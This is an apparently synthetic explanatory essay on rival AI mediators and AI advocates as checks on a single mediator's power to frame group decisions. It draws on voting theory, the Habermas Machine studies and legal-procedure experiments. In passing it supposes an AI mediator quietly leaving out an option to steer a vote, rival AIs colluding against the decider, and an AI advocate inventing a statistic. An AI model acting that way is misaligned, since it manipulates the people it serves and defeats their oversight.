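# Rival AI mediators and AI advocates as a check on one mediator's power to frame a decision

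## How the writer of the options can decide the outcome

An AI mediator takes in a group's views and writes the summary, list of options or joint statement that the group then considers. Rival AI mediators and AI advocates are two proposed checks on the influence that one such system can have over a decision. Both follow the old practice of hearing from more than one party before deciding. The problem is also older than AI. Whoever writes the options can affect which one wins, even when everybody votes freely and nobody changes their mind.

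AI mediators mostly work in the same few steps. People write down their views on a question in their own words. A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) groups similar comments and drafts a summary or some options. The group votes or comments on the draft, and the model may then revise it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, urge machine-learning researchers to build tools for this kind of public discussion, mainly because the tools could include many more people. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, partly because trained facilitators have to read, sort and distil what everyone contributes. A language model can do that work for thousands of people at little extra cost per person. Pol.is already sorts opinions into clusters in real time, and an experimental system called the Habermas Machine drafts statements that a whole group might endorse.

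Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people wrote from AI that generates statements of agreement, and they think the latter risks replacing human deliberation. The distinction is useful but protects a group less than it may seem to, because a system that only selects human-written positions still chooses which ones to include. They also cite a 2025 finding by Zhu and colleagues that language model summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the comments are entered. An option can therefore drop out of a summary without anyone intending to remove it.

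### Framing power and agenda power

Suppose a residents' association has ninety members, one vacant site and three plans for it: an arts centre (A), a bus station (B) and a clinic (C). An AI mediator collects the members' views and prepares the vote.

Framing power is the ability to affect a decision by choosing the considerations and words used to describe the issue. If the summary describes the clinic as a doctor within walking distance, some members will probably rank it higher than if the summary focuses on its running costs. Agenda power is the ability to affect a decision by choosing which options go forward and in what order. A mediator uses it by leaving the clinic off the ballot or saving it for the last vote.

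Framing power usually works by changing what people think of a plan. Agenda power can change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion, which makes it harder to notice. A member who sees that her views didn't change during the meeting may conclude that nobody influenced the decision.

### Riker's heresthetic

The American political scientist William Riker (1920–1993), who brought game theory into the study of politics, named this kind of influence heresthetic. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, described it as "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly", in contrast to rhetoric, which converts people by argument. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, in their memoir *William Harrison Riker*, describe it as manipulating the structure of issues for political advantage, and they follow the idea into his later work on how campaigns choose their issues.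 Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, told twelve stories of heresthetic, including one from the Roman Senate.

In AD 105 the consul Afranius Dexter died violently. Nobody knew whether his household had killed him or, if so, whether he had ordered it. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny the Younger, a senator, described the debate in a letter translated on the website Roman Letters. He wanted to acquit the freedmen, some senators wanted to banish them to an island, and others wanted to execute them. The last two groups sat together so that they could jointly outvote acquittal and settle their own disagreement afterwards. Pliny insisted on counting the three groups separately. The senator who had proposed death then withdrew his proposal and switched to banishment, taking his followers with him. Pliny guessed that he feared acquittal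 would win a three-way vote.

The translations differ on how much support acquittal had. In the version on Roman Letters, more senators favoured acquittal than the other two proposals "put together". If so, Pliny would have won under any method of counting and had no need to argue about it. Hansley (2025), in *The Suspicious Death of Consul Afranius Dexter and the Chaotic Trial*, quotes a translation in which acquittal had more support than either of the other proposals alone. That reading makes sense of everyone's behaviour. Pliny does not record which of the last two proposals won, though Hansley assumes exile did.

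If, to use invented numbers, 40 of every hundred senators favored acquittal, 30 banishment and 30 death, a three-way count would acquit the freedmen. A vote between acquittal and banishment would send them to the island by 60 to 40, since those who wanted death preferred banishment to acquittal. Pliny changed the voting rule, and his opponent responded by withdrawing an option. As far as the letter shows, neither persuaded anyone about what the freedmen deserved.

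Adding an issue can influence a decision as effectively as removing an option. According to Riker, Senator Chauncey Depew of New York attached a voting-rights rider in 1902 to the proposed constitutional amendment for the direct election of senators. Riker took this as typical of how politicians manipulate a choice by adding issues to it. Mackie (2009) disputes the story in *Assuming irrational actors*. The example also shows that framing and agenda power partly overlap, because a new clause in a proposal brings new considerations.

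### Three plans, three winners

Now suppose each of the ninety members of the residents' association has a clear and consistent ranking of the three plans. Thirty rank the arts centre first, the bus station second and the clinic third (A>B>C), thirty rank them B>C>A, and thirty rank them C>A>B. The mediator puts only two of the plans on the ballot.

| On the ballot | Left out | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
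| A and B | C | 60 to 30 | A |
| B and C | A | 60 to 30 | B |
| A and C | B | 60 to 30 | C |

Any of the three plans can win by two to one, depending on which one is left out. The missing plan is always the one that would have beaten the winner. For example, the arts centre wins when the clinic is missing, although 60 of the 90 members prefer the clinic to the arts centre. A mediator who knows the members' rankings can therefore get a particular result by leaving out the one plan that would defeat the intended winner, without misdescribing anything. An AI mediator is well placed to do this because it has just collected everyone's views in writing.

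An accidental omission can have the same effect. If the order in which comments go into the model determines which two plans reach the ballot, it also determines what the association builds. Enríquez and colleagues recommend that AI systems provide several options because people anchor on a single recommendation. That advice is sensible, but the mediator in this example already provides two options, and the omission still decides the vote.

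A majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, occurs when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and yet another prefers C to A. The essay *Can Populism Be Defended?* illustrates it with a committee of three. Each member's preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), but the group's majority preferences are not.

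### Two mediators and one ballot

Suppose the association brings in a second AI mediator. The first offers the arts centre and the bus station, and the second offers the bus station and the clinic. Members can compare the lists, and the thirty who want a clinic see that the first list left it out. The members are then choosing among all three plans again, which brings back the cycle.

A single vote now gives each of the three plans 30 votes. Scoring does not break the tie, because with two points for a first place and one for a second, every plan gets 90. The association could instead vote in two rounds, first between two of the plans and then between the winner and the third. The result would then depend on which plans meet first, and on whether members vote for the plan they prefer in each round or vote in the first with the second in mind.

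| First round | Waiting | Winner if members vote their preference | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

In the top row, if members vote their preference, A beats B and then loses to C. The waiting plan always wins, so whoever sets the order will hold their favourite back. Pliny objected to voting in rounds for this reason. He compared the waiting proposal to a gladiator who draws a bye and then meets the survivor of the first fight, and he complained that the chances are no longer equal after the first vote.

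If members look ahead, the arts centre's supporters see that winning the first round would lead to the clinic, their last choice. They vote for the bus station instead, and it beats the clinic. Tactical voting changes which order produces which winner, but the person who sets the order can still choose the winner.

The association might prefer to vote on whose list to use. Members can work out that the first list will lead to the arts centre and the second to the bus station, so the vote decides between those two, and the arts centre wins by 60 to 30. The clinic is excluded again, although everyone now knows it was an option and 60 members prefer it to the arts centre. Competition between the mediators has exposed the omission, but the power to decide the outcome has moved to whoever sets the rule for choosing.

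### Whether cycles happen

Riker thought something close to this happened at the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787. In July the delegates had voted to have the national legislature, rather than special electors, choose the president. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina moved that the two houses elect by joint ballot, and the motion passed by seven states to four. A motion for electors then tied. On Riker's reading, plain legislative election had beaten electors, the joint ballot had beaten plain legislative election, and electors had tied with the joint ballot. The delegates saw a deadlock and sent the question to a committee. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who opposed legislative election, had many allies there, and the committee invented the electoral college. Riker thought legislative election would probably have survived without Rutledge's third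 option.

The evidence for the cycle is thin. One of its three links is a tie, and the votes were taken a month apart, with delegates coming and going in between. Riker also inferred that at least six delegates had voted tactically on an earlier motion, against their real preferences. If they did, roll calls are a poor guide to what delegates wanted. Mackie (2009), in *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, begins his rebuttals with the convention. His book *Democracy Defended* concludes that each of Riker's examples of harmful manipulation is mistaken, and that cycles are very unlikely in theory and have no practical importance. *Can Populism Be Defended?* is more reserved, and finds the book less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory.

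If Mackie is right in this dispute, competition between mediators does more good than the three-plan example suggests. If the clinic's supporters instead ranked the bus station second and the arts centre third, the bus station would beat each of the other plans by 60 to 30. A single mediator could still defeat it by leaving it out, but a rival would only need to put it back for it to win in every order of voting, whether or not members look ahead.

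If cycles are rare, whoever sets the voting rule would have less power, but still some. Pliny's Senate probably had no cycle, because banishment would have beaten both acquittal and death in head-to-head votes, provided that those who favoured acquittal preferred exile to execution. But banishment would have lost a three-way count.

### The two proposals

One proposal gives each side its own AI advocate, a system that argues for one person, faction or answer. An advocate for the clinic's supporters would object if the clinic were dropped from the ballot, and would contest a description that mentioned only its running costs. The other proposal uses rival mediators. Each writes its own summary or options for the whole group, and the group can check them against each other.

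Neither proposal settles who sets the question. Both of the association's mediators assumed that the members should build something, so comparing their lists doesn't help a member who would rather sell the site.

A judge, a jury, the participants, a crowd of raters or a voting rule also has to choose between the rivals, and the two-round votes show how much the outcome can depend on which of these makes the choice.

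Competition between AIs also has drawbacks. Members have to read two summaries instead of one, and advocates built to win arguments may drive the factions further apart. The rivals may also collude, meaning they sustain an outcome that suits them and harms the decider, with or without an explicit agreement. If both mediators leave out the clinic, the second list only gives the members a reason to trust the first.

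## One AI writes the group's statement: the Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe building the Habermas Machine, a single AI mediator, mostly at Google DeepMind and testing it on adults in the United Kingdom. The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as a caucus mediator, dealing with each party in private and then proposing something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another and learn about the rest of the group's views only through the statements the machine writes.

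### From five opinions to one statement

A typical group had five people and spent about fifteen minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.

The machine combines two language models with a voting rule. The generative model, a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, takes in all the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly.

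A much smaller reward model then predicts how each participant would rank the sixteen candidates. Given one person's opinion and one candidate, it produces a score. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model. In that model the chance that someone prefers statement x to statement y depends only on the difference between the two scores, s(x) and s(y):

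P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Sorting the candidates by score produces a predicted ballot for each person.

The voting rule combines the predicted ballots and picks a winner. The machine repeats this procedure several times, so the group gets several statements to consider. Each was chosen over fifteen other drafts using only predicted ballots.

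The participants then rank the statements, and the same rule picks a winner. Each person writes a private critique of it. The generative model uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised candidates, which go through another simulated election and another real one. Finally, the participants choose between the original and revised winners.

### How the Schulze method counts the ballots

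The voting rule is the Schulze method, which the German mathematician Markus Schulze devised. It compares every pair of statements by counting how many people prefer each one. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins. A majority cycle is harder to resolve. Suppose nine people rank three drafts, P, Q and R.

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| P>Q>R | 4 |
| R>P>Q | 3 |
| Q>R>P | 2 |

P beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. The Schulze method settles the cycle by comparing chains of majorities, where a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. The chain from P through Q to R has majorities of 7 and 6, so its strength is 6. R's majority over P is only 5, so P finishes above R. P also finishes above Q, because its majority of 7 over Q is stronger than the chain from Q through R to P, which has a strength of 5, so P wins. If all the majorities in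 a cycle are the same size, as with the residents' association's three plans, the method produces a tie.

The method considers every pair at once, so nobody can gain agenda power by holding a favourite back for the last vote. But the choice of which drafts to include still matters. If Q had never been written, R would have beaten P by 5 to 4. Including Q makes P win instead, even though Q itself loses.

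Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, a property called independence of clones. Suppose five of the nine people prefer P and four prefer Q, and the model adds a close copy of P. If everyone voted only for their favourite, P's supporters might split three to two, and Q would win with four votes. Under the Schulze method, both versions of P beat Q by 5 to 4, so one of them wins. This is useful when one model writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions, since it will probably repeat itself.

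Rankings also limit how much people can gain by exaggerating. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that a predecessor of the machine added up how strongly each person was likely to favour a statement. That approach assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and someone could gain influence by overstating theirs.

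### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Each round had no critique stage, and the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

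A separate panel of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. It found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The machine therefore did somewhat better than the human mediators, mostly on clarity, but those mediators were trained amateurs, not professionals.

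Critiques improved the statements. In the three main cohorts, 64% to 68% of final choices favoured the revised statement over the original. The researchers ran another experiment with 245 people to test whether participants simply preferred whatever came last and had taken them some effort. All of them wrote critiques, then ranked statements from versions of the machine with and without access to the critiques. They ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

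Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, members rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

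This convergence may not be due entirely to the AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar effect in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that private mediation itself brings people together.

After two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. A good mediator would hope for this, but it also shows how much influence the writer of the statement has.

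### How much weight minorities received

Group members disagreed at the start of about 77% of rounds in the main cohorts. The majority then grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

To check whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a "no" statement and a "yes" statement and placed every opinion and group statement along it. From these positions, they estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statements. In the first statements the weight was 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group. In the revised statements it was 0.36, which exceeded that share.

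The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. The gain is modest, and the measure captures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no, so a revision could move towards "no" without including any of the minority's reasons.

### One writer for all the drafts

Inside the Habermas Machine, drafts compete in the simulated election, the winners compete for the group's votes, and the revised statement competes with the original. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

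But one model writes all the drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse or representative, beyond preventing the model from proposing exactly the same statement twice. The sixteen drafts may therefore differ in wording but share the same omission, such as leaving out the clinic in the residents' association example, and the Schulze method can only choose among them.

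The simulated votes also come from a single reward model. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that it may misjudge people from under-represented groups or those who struggle to put their views into words. If so, a draft those people would have liked could lose before anyone sees it.

The participants did not choose the questions. Tessler and colleagues wrote 175 examples, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and screened those down to about 5,500. Screening was reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers wanted to avoid offensive exchanges. In a real decision, producing the questions this way would give the organisers and the model a good deal of control over what the group discusses.

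The comparison with human mediators was the only experiment in which groups chose between statements by independent writers. Participants preferred the machine's statement overall, but they preferred the human's in 44% of comparisons, so even an amateur rival was often useful.

### Evidence that AI summaries leave people out

Each Habermas Machine statement covered at most five opinions. Summaries of larger discussions give more reason to worry about a single AI writer. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how 18 language models summarized 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. The researchers trained a separate model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion.

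The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. For two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, which scored about 0.036 lower than the rest across all ten questions. Randomly chosen opinions scored only about 0.001 lower. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%, so the models under-represented two largely separate sets of people.

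These gaps are small on a scale of 0 to 1, but so is the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores, at about 0.07. The scoring model's ratings also have a correlation of only roughly 0.48 with human ratings. Still, the gap is hard to dismiss, because it appeared in every model and random selection did not reproduce it. This consistency also hints that different makers' systems may share a slant, which would make a rival mediator a weaker check.

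Enríquez and colleagues repeated a claim that AI summaries change with the order of the comments. This study offers less support for that claim. Its introduction lists order bias among the problems it identifies, but when the researchers tested two models on 500 and 1,000 comments, they found no consistent relationship between a comment's position and how well the summary represented it.

Order mattered much more in parliamentary debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, which was impossible if the summary left the speaker out, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech.

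The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out, while GPT-5 showed much less of this pattern. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. Summarising each speech separately and then merging the summaries did reduce it, especially when the researchers first grouped the material into issues, positions, arguments and proposals.

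Summarizing in steps also made a political difference easier to see. Phi-4's one-step summaries had omitted too many speakers for the researchers to compare parties, but its stepwise summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Claude models showed a similar pattern, mainly because their summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers said, not because they misquoted those speakers' opponents. Speakers of languages with less text online also tended to be represented less well, even when the models worked from official English translations.

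The two studies probably found different results on order because their tasks differ. Parliamentary speeches are long, and a summary has to attribute each argument to its speaker, whereas survey comments are short and anonymous. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

These findings matter for plans to use AI mediators with large groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in stages. Cunningham and colleagues give some reason to expect that working in stages would help with order. But it could hurt a scattered minority. A view held by one resident in ten might have a single supporter at each table, and if the table statements leave it out, it never reaches the later stages.

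### Whether slanted statements changed minds

The Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly provides the most direct evidence against worrying about its slant. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Small groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions in 2023. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move.

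Separate groups may have moved in the same direction because they found the same arguments convincing, or because the same model wrote all their statements. To test the second explanation, the researchers counted how often each group's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, and checked whether groups with more of these statements moved further towards agreement. They found no statistically significant link. An earlier test of whether statements that favoured the majority drew people towards it also found no statistically significant link.

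This evidence counts against a large effect but does not rule out a modest one, since both estimates were positive (0.058 and 0.11, each with a standard error of about 0.07). Tessler and colleagues go too far when they write in their summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". A stronger test would have been to give some groups a mediator built on a different model and check whether their views shifted in the same direction.

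The test also measures only changes in belief, and a mediator can use agenda power without changing anyone's beliefs. If every statement about prisons left out victims' views, a group could endorse the best statement without any member changing their opinion, and the analysis would not detect the omission.

### What votes and critiques can correct

Voting works well when at least one draft is good. If the generative model writes a one-sided statement and a balanced one, the simulated election will often remove the one-sided draft before the group votes, and the group can pick the balanced one. But voting cannot add anything to the drafts, so a participant can rank the statements but can't use the ranking to report that all of them leave out an objection.

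Suppose one member of a group discussing the voting age worries about parties campaigning in schools, and no statement mentions this. She can raise this worry in her critique, and the extra weight that minorities received after critiques suggests that the machine often takes them into account. But the same model that missed the point decides how to include it. The other members see only the new wording, which might say that "some people have concerns about schools", and not her critique.

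She is also the only participant who can notice the omission, because nobody else has read her opinion. Each member can check a statement against their own opinion but not against the other members' opinions. If the mediator writes that most members support a lower voting age when only two out of five do, the other three cannot know that they are the majority. A second mediator with access to the same opinions could expose the mistake. Publishing the opinions could also expose it, though people might then be less frank.

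Participants may also exaggerate their critiques if they understand that objections pull the statement towards the person objecting. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recognise that the machine relies on people reporting their views sincerely, and they call for research on what happens when people don't. The participants in these experiments had little reason to exaggerate, as no policy depended on the result.

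Tessler, Evans and colleagues also propose showing participants the rankings the machine predicts for them, so they can correct any mistakes. This would make the simulated election more accurate and give people some control over a stage they currently don't see. But one model would still write all the drafts being ranked.

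## Opposing lawyers or one investigating judge

The Habermas Machine works rather like a judge who questions everybody in private and writes up the case alone, except that the group makes the final decision. In continental Europe, judges do much of this work, while English and American courts leave it to opposing lawyers. Lawyers had argued for a century over which system gets closer to the truth before researchers at the University of North Carolina began comparing the two in the laboratory in the 1970s.

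### How the two procedures work

Under inquisitorial procedure, an official investigates the case. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes a typical criminal trial of this kind. The judge first reads a file that summarises what the potential witnesses know. At the trial, each witness gives an account in their own words. The judge asks most of the questions, and the lawyers for both sides then ask about anything the judge missed. The witnesses belong to the court, and a lawyer who rehearses one beforehand comes close to committing a crime.

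Under adversarial procedure, each party gathers its own evidence and presents its own case. Lawyers call their own witnesses, often after going over the testimony with them, and cross-examine the other side's. The judge or jury mostly listens.

Both arrangements can mislead whoever decides the case. An investigating judge who has read the file starts with a tentative theory and may notice evidence that fits it more readily than evidence that doesn't. Judges and jurors who listen to opposing lawyers can keep an open mind for longer, but a juror can't question a witness at the moment it matters, and the judge and jury may never hear a fact that both parties prefer to leave out.

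The two systems also overlap in practice, as Diamond and Zeisel (1977) point out in a review of *Procedural Justice*, the book in which John Thibaut and Laurens Walker collected the North Carolina experiments. European trials have opposing lawyers too, and many American judges take firm control of their courtrooms, so the laboratory versions exaggerate the contrast.

### The same facts from one voice or two

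Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested whether opposing presentations offset a decider's initial bias. College students judged whether a man who had used force in response to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had and half that he hadn't. They biased half of the students towards guilt by first reading them a series of cases in which most of the people involved had acted unlawfully.

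In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out 25 facts. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all 50, sorted into the same two blocks.

The number of presenters made no significant difference to the unbiased students. The biased students returned significantly more guilty verdicts when they heard a single presenter. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the facts that suggested guilt. The side that came last had more influence on the verdict.

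Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an obvious partisan tells them and are less critical of someone who seems balanced. If so, part of an AI mediator's framing power comes from its appearance of neutrality. But both versions of the trial contained the same fifty facts, so the experiment can't show whether a second presenter would expose omissions, which are the larger worry about a single mediator.

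Damaska thought the experiment did not test what the researchers had said it would. The students received the facts as already settled and never weighed any evidence, so the exercise was closer to closing arguments than to a trial. Nobody had established the right verdict, so the students who followed their bias may have been correct. The "inquisitorial" students only listened, although in that procedure the decider is supposed to investigate.

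He accepted a narrower result, that in a close case two opposing summaries counteract an expectation of guilt better than one summary does. This result is probably the relevant one for AI mediation, since group members also receive summaries prepared by someone else.

### Searching harder with a weak case

Defenders of adversarial procedure claim that partisan lawyers find more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a similar tavern case. Half had to advance one party's interests, and part of their pay depended on the verdict. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student was also told whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral.

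The students then had five chances to buy facts with points they could otherwise keep, and each extra fact cost more than the last. For some students, 25% of the facts they found favoured their side, and for others it was 50% or 75%. Finally, they chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutrals only when the evidence was against them. When 25% of the facts favored their side, partisans bought an average of 24.5 facts if they expected a neutral opponent and 27.5 if they expected another partisan. Neutrals in the matching conditions bought 19.0 and 21.5.

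The researchers then paired the students' results to see what a judge would have received. The percentages in the table are each side's share of the facts, with the partisan's share first in the mixed pairs.

| Pair of lawyers | Facts they found | Facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 |
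| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | 36–64 |

Two partisans shifted the balance of what the judge heard only when the evidence was lopsided, and always in favour of the weaker side. Most of the shift came from the weaker side buying more facts. On average, a partisan with the weak case bought 27.5 facts, about a quarter of which (6.9) helped her client. Her opponent bought only 17, three-quarters of which (12.75) helped his. If each passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would receive 6.9 out of 19.6 in her favour, or 35%. If both had bought the same number, her share would have stayed at 25%.

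Lind and colleagues see this as protection against an unlucky search. If the lawyers happen to find an unrepresentative batch of facts, two partisans reduce the error that two neutrals would pass on to the judge. They acknowledge, however, that when the facts really are 25–75, the judge gets a weaker impression of the stronger case than it deserves.

The judge would not have received more facts in total. Pairs presented about 18 to 20 different facts, and the number did not differ reliably between the systems.

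The rows with one partisan matter most for AI advocates, because advocates work as a check only if each side has one. If the clinic's supporters in the residents' association had their own AI advocate and everybody else relied on a neutral mediator, the members would probably get an account biased in its favour, whatever the clinic's merits.

Partisans also passed on slightly more facts against their own clients when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues think the contest led partisans to mistake some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that a lawyer who expects the other side to raise a weakness prefers to mention it first. Defence lawyers often ask their own clients about a criminal record for this reason.

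Diamond and Zeisel's main objection is that each student had only one case. An overworked public defender with a weak case might settle it or put the effort into a more promising one. An AI advocate doesn't have a caseload in quite the same way, although somebody still pays for its searches.

### Interviews that change the testimony

The facts in the 1973 experiment were fixed statements that a lawyer could only reveal or withhold, but a witness's memory can change. Damaska warned that a witness preparing with a lawyer may fill gaps in memory with whatever the lawyer seems to expect, and later sincerely remember the additions as things they saw.

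*Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) reports two studies of how a lawyer's partisanship affects witness testimony. Psychology students, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, acted as witnesses and watched a film of a fight. Other students playing partisan or neutral lawyers then interviewed them, and the witnesses testified a week after seeing the film. In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer gave testimony that leaned towards that lawyer's client. People who then judged the case from the testimony leaned the same way.

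The lawyer's personality also affected the testimony. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expect trained lawyers to have a stronger effect than the students in the simulation did, but caution that real courts may have safeguards the simulation lacked.

These studies are relevant to any AI advocate that interviews the people it represents. Suppose an advocate for the clinic asks members how far they have to travel to see a doctor, but not how often they need one. Their answers will favour the clinic, and some members may care more about it after the interview than before. A rival advocate would find this change hard to detect, because the record would contain only the members' own words. A second mediator could detect it more easily if it interviewed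 the same people separately, or if members wrote down their views before any AI questioned them, as participants did with the Habermas Machine.

Taking an adversarial role can affect advocates as well as witnesses. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review in a law and social science journal, links playing such a role to distorted readings of the evidence and to beliefs and emotions that match the role. If people who follow an AI advocate's case become similarly attached to their side, AI advocates could deepen a group's divisions.

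### Who holds the information

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, measured how often hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were. The inquisitorial procedure did better when information was private, meaning roughly that only one party knew the decisive fact, while the adversarial procedure did better when information was correlated, so that what one party knew gave the other a lead. This is plausible, since a lawyer needs some idea of what the other side is hiding to challenge it.

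Rival mediators that read the same comments are in the second situation. If one leaves out the clinic, the other can notice the omission. But if the city has told only the bus station's backers that it plans to reroute the main road, a rival advocate may have no evidence of the plan. A neutral party with the right to question everyone would probably have a better chance of finding out.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also find that neither system is always better, for a different reason. They assume that partisans each present their most favourable evidence, while a neutral reports the average. Suppose five studies rate a plan at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7. The average is 1. Partisans would present the 7 and the −2, and someone who took the midpoint would settle on 2.5. An unusual result can therefore affect a contest far more than a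 neutral summary. But the parties in their model know more than the neutral does.

### When interested parties reveal everything

Economists have worked out conditions under which a decider can rely on information from people with a stake in the outcome. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume this information is verifiable, so a party can stay silent but can't lie.

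Under that assumption, even a single partisan may have to reveal everything. Suppose the arts centre's advocate knows how many visitors to expect. Members who know that this figure exists and what the advocate wants can treat silence as a sign of the worst possible figure. An advocate with an excellent figure will therefore publish it, and so will one with a mediocre figure, because members would otherwise assume something worse. Only an advocate with the worst figure has nothing to gain by publishing it, and members can infer that figure from the silence.

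This argument requires members to know which facts exist and to draw conclusions from silence. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the decider is sophisticated and well informed, but is not generally enough if the decider is neither. The version published in 1986 also describes cases where competition makes up for a decider's limits, most obviously when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If every fact that hurts the arts centre helps the clinic, one advocate or the other will reveal it, so members don't need to know that it exists or to draw conclusions from silence.

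As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. This condition is easier to violate than it seems. If both plans would destroy the same old oak trees, neither advocate has a reason to mention them, and no advocate represents the members who would rather leave the site alone. The theory of competing AI advisers addresses a related question, how the advisers' interests must differ for a group of them to be useful.

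Experiments suggest that people are not good at interpreting silence. In a laboratory test of disclosure, receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld, and senders took advantage by staying quiet (Jin, Luca and Martin 2015, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*). Telling participants after each round what the senders had withheld slowly moved behaviour towards full disclosure. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann 2025) examines how many steps of reasoning people follow, which matters because each further disclosure in the argument depends on another step. A group that votes once on a vacant site gets no practice rounds, so relying on opposed advocates is safer than relying on its members' scepticism.

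The model also assumes that disclosure is free and lying is impossible. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, by Kartik, Lee and Suen, shows that adding parties can leave the decider worse off when disclosure is costly. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decider can rely on two equally informed parties with opposed interests when misreporting is prohibitively expensive. Perjury laws and professional discipline penalize lying in court. An AI advocate that invents a statistic faces no comparable penalty unless its operator does. AI debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, depends on the opposing AI to catch the invention.

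### Why two partisans may search better than one neutral

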